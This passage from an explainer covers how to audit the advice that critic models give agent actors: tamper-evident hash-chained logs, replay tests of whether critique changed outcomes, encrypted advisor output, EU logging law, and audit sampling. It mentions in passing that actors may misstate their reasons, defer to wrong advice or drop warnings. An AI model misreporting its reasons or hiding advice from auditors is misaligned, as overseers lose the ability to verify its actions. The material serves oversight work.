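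Some of these fields are more reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates entries that software logs directly from those that someone infers afterwards and those that the agent declares about itself. In the example, the change to the code is a direct log entry. If a judge model assigned the label "accepted", that label is an inference. The actor's stated reason for refusing is only a declaration and may not be the real one. An advice record should mark each field as logged, inferred or declared.

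### Keeping the record complete and hard to alter

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties that an agent system needs to be auditable. The table gives an example of how an advice record could fall short on each.

| Property | Auditor's question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The record notes that a critic commented but omits the comment |
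| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a safety check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | It has no severity field |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It doesn't show whether the filter or the actor dropped a warning |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

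If a company has a rule that every severe warning must reach a person, but its log has no severity field, an auditor can't tell whether the company followed the rule, no matter how many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. Developers should therefore write down the rules they want to check before they choose the log's fields.

To protect a record from later changes, software can link its entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If $e_i$ is entry $i$, its fingerprint also depends on the one before:

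$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Editing entry 12 changes $h_{12}$ and every later fingerprint, so anyone with a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the edit. But whoever controls the whole log could edit an entry and recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, so someone outside the team should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, much less than a language model takes to write a critique.

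A hash chain can't show that an entry was never written. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, addresses this by letting only one component make decisions. Agents send it their proposed changes, and each decision adds exactly one entry to a log from which nothing can be deleted. The entry records the rule the change would have broken if it was declined, or the new state of the system if it was accepted.

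A developer could treat suggestions the same way by making the filter the only route from the critics to the actor. The number of suggestions entering the filter should then equal the total it passes on, merges and withholds. In the `/safedir` example, four suggestions went in, and the filter passed on two, merged one and withheld one. Sterling proves that the design records every decision, but the proof doesn't cover whether outside information is correct when it arrives.

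The record should also include people's decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model and instructions were in use that day and who had approved them, but this information is often scattered across configuration files and emails. The paper proposes recording approvals and exceptions as events alongside the technical data. For critics, one such event would be a change to the filter's threshold, because the threshold determines which warnings the actor never sees.

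Existing systems do little of this. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of recording systems and found none that reported signatures or other protection against tampering. None of the benchmarks they cataloged tested the whole chain from evidence to outcome. They selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems.

If the logs are lost, an auditor might still be able to work out from the text which agent wrote which passage. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent slightly favors certain words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can detect the pattern. This works only if the agents add this pattern as they write. It also wouldn't help much with critics, because the actor usually writes the final text in its own words and withheld suggestions never appear in it.

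### Whether the advice made a difference

How often a model accepts advice is easy to count but is a poor measure of the advice's influence. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the actor, proposes an explanation, and another copy, the critic, challenges it. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, divided the critiques from four cases into 332 demands and labeled the actor's reply to each.

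| Label | What the actor did | Share of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdrew, corrected or weakened its claim | 61% |
| Answered | Gave a reason for refusing | 27% |
| Partly addressed | Left part of the demand unmet | 9% |
| Dropped | Ignored the demand | 3% |

The actor clearly engaged with the criticism, but the judge labeled the actor's replies, not its final explanations, and was instructed not to consider who was right. Since models often give in to wrong advice, the 61% could reflect good criticism, deference or both. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't show how much the critiques changed the final explanations or whether the changes were improvements.

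To find out whether advice had an effect, someone has to rerun the task without it. As Wang and colleagues point out, a log can record that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without the message.

Byun and colleagues ran this kind of test. They kept the opening explanations fixed and ran the rest of the process with zero, one or five rounds of critique, five times each for all four cases. A judge then compared matching explanations from different runs and decided whether they described the same biological mechanism. Because two runs with identical settings can also differ, the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

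$$\Delta = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is the share of explanations that differ between runs with different numbers of rounds, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average share that differ between runs with the same number.

In the first case, runs without critique always led to the same mechanisms, while pairs of runs with one round of critique differed in 58% of comparisons, so the average variation within a setting was 29%. The difference between runs with and without critique was 35.4 points above that average, so they must have differed in about 64% of comparisons. Across the four cases, the first round of critique added an average of 34.5 points beyond ordinary variation, and going from one round to five added only 1.3.

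Critique therefore had a large effect, but much of it varied from run to run. An auditor who reran a task only once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a particular suggestion. The experiment also can't show whether critique made the explanations more accurate, because nobody knows the true mechanisms.

The result of a replay also depends on what counts as a different outcome. When Byun and colleagues replaced the first step in an explanation's causal chain, the judge classified the result as a different mechanism in 83% of cases, while a comparison of embeddings did so in only 8%. The judge's figure ranged from 38% to 96% depending on its instructions. For code, tests make it easier to tell whether outcomes differ, as long as they cover the behavior that matters.

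A developer could test the advice on the `/safedir` function as follows:

1. Restore the code and the conversation to their state just before the advice arrived.
2. Let the actor continue ten times with the recorded advice and ten times without it.
3. Run the same tests on all 20 results, including one that follows a symbolic link.

Suppose nine of the ten runs with advice pass, compared with three of the ten without it. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a standard error of

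$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} = 0.17$$

That is far more than chance would explain. If seven of the runs without advice had passed, the difference would be only 20 points with the same standard error, and the developer would need more runs.

To test a single suggestion, the developer can remove it and leave the rest. If two suggestions are duplicates, removing only one may change nothing because the actor still receives the other, so the developer should remove them together.

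Replays are too expensive to run for every suggestion. They also need a safe copy of the environment, so that testing whether the advice mattered doesn't, for example, cancel a customer's flight again. Replays become harder once a company retires the model version in the record.

### Advice that developers can't read

With some advisor models, developers can't complete an advice record because neither they nor the auditor can read the advice. Anthropic's advisor tool returns readable text if the advisor is Claude Opus 4.8, but an encrypted string if it is the newer Opus 5.5. When the developer's program sends that string back with the next request, Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the plain text in the actor's prompt.

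The same restriction applies to Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers. The service reports each consultation in a stream of events, but with some advisor models, developers see only a placeholder marked "redacted" instead of the advice, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. The policy depends on the advisor model, and Anthropic can change the policy without changing the interface. Some actors can use only advisors whose advice is hidden.

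Developers can still see much of the information about a consultation, including which model gave advice, when it did so and how many tokens it used. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that shows this activity on a timeline and lets developers download the events. But the events don't include what Anthropic sent to the advisor, so a developer who wants a record of the advisor's evidence has to save the conversation up to that point. The advice can also arrive after the event that marks the end of the consultation, so logging software shouldn't close the record at that event.

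In *Advisor*, a tutorial published by Anthropic (Avilla, 2026), Sonnet 5 had to design a system for refunding payments and consulted Opus 5 once. The log includes the cost of the consultation ($0.07 of the session's $0.21), but the advice is hidden. The only readable account of the advice comes from Sonnet, which was instructed to explain what it changed and listed seven changes, such as a second safeguard against refunding more than the customer paid.

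This account is useful, but it comes from Sonnet, the model that received the advice. Sonnet compares the result with its "initial draft", but the published output doesn't include a draft from before the consultation. A reader can't check whether the advisor proposed all seven changes, or whether it also gave a warning that Sonnet didn't act on.

Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for hiding the advice. OpenAI did something similar in June 2026, when its coding agent, Codex, began encrypting the instructions a main agent gives its subagents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI hasn't explained why either. Some developers suspect that it wants to stop competitors from training on the instructions. Another possible reason is privacy, since encryption lets OpenAI pass information between requests without storing readable text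 on its servers.

Neither reason is fully convincing for Anthropic, though either might apply. Anyone with access to Opus 5.5 can ask it for advice and read the answer, so encryption keeps relatively little from competitors. Encryption isn't necessary for privacy either, because Opus 4.8 returns its advice as plain text through the same tool.

Developers who need a complete record have a few options:

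- **Use an advisor that returns plain text.** Opus 4.8 does, but it is an older model and can't advise newer ones such as Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5.
- **Run the exchange in their own software.** The program sends the conversation to a second model and passes the answer to the actor, so it can save the text. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to models from different companies, already runs this kind of loop for actors from companies other than Anthropic.
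- **Ask the actor to list every suggestion before responding to it.** This works with any advisor, but the actor may leave something out.

Developers can still measure the effect of hidden advice by comparing runs with and without the advisor. But the advisor writes new advice each time, so this measures the effect of consulting it in general rather than the effect of the recorded advice. Developers also can't remove a single suggestion to test its effect, because they can't read the advice.

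When a session contains no advice, the log should record why. If Anthropic's server refuses a pairing of models in Claude Code, the session continues without an advisor and the user sees no error. Without a recorded reason, an auditor couldn't tell whether the actor didn't call the advisor or had none available.

### Whether the law requires such records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the logs must let regulators check whether a system operated as intended and met its obligations. An ordinary coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants generally would.

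If a critic's advice led such a system to reject an applicant, a log without that advice might not explain the decision. Recording the advice therefore seems reasonable, but this is an inference from the purpose of the logs, not an explicit rule about critics. The duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

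Encrypted messages could make compliance harder. Vaughan (2026) argues that a company using Codex for regulated work can't reconstruct an important decision on its own if only OpenAI can decrypt the instructions behind it. The same argument applies to encrypted advice, because a company that kept every log entry might still be unable to explain what its system did.

### How many suggestions to check

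A busy system may produce thousands of suggestions a week, so auditors have to work from samples. Suppose an auditor randomly chooses 60 suggestions that the actor accepted and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a share $q$ of all accepted suggestions were faulty, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{60}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 0.049$$

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of accepted suggestions are faulty. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit. If the auditor finds one fault, the limit rises to 7.7%. To get it below 1%, the auditor would need to check 299 suggestions and find no faults.

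This calculation assumes that the auditor spots every fault. If the auditor spots only 70%, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7%. Auditors should look at the code and the evidence before they read the actor's explanation, because people who start from a model's account tend to keep most of it.

The 60 suggestions also need to be independent. If they all come from three long tasks, one misunderstanding could affect 20 of them, and an auditor would learn much less than from 60 independent suggestions. Choosing 60 tasks at random and checking one suggestion from each is safer, although tasks with many suggestions then need more weight in the estimate. The result applies only to the models and instructions in use at the time, so a new version of the critic needs a new sample.

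Sampling can also miss rare but serious faults. If one accepted suggestion in 200 would cause data loss, a sample of 60 would contain no such suggestion 74% of the time. Suggestions that would lead an agent to delete data or send money should therefore get a separate, more thorough check, preferably before the agent acts.

Sampling accepted suggestions would not have uncovered the mistake in the `/safedir` record, because the actor refused the relevant suggestion. Auditors need separate samples of refused and withheld suggestions. Problems that no critic raised won't appear in any of these samples, so auditors also have to review some of the finished work without looking at the advice.
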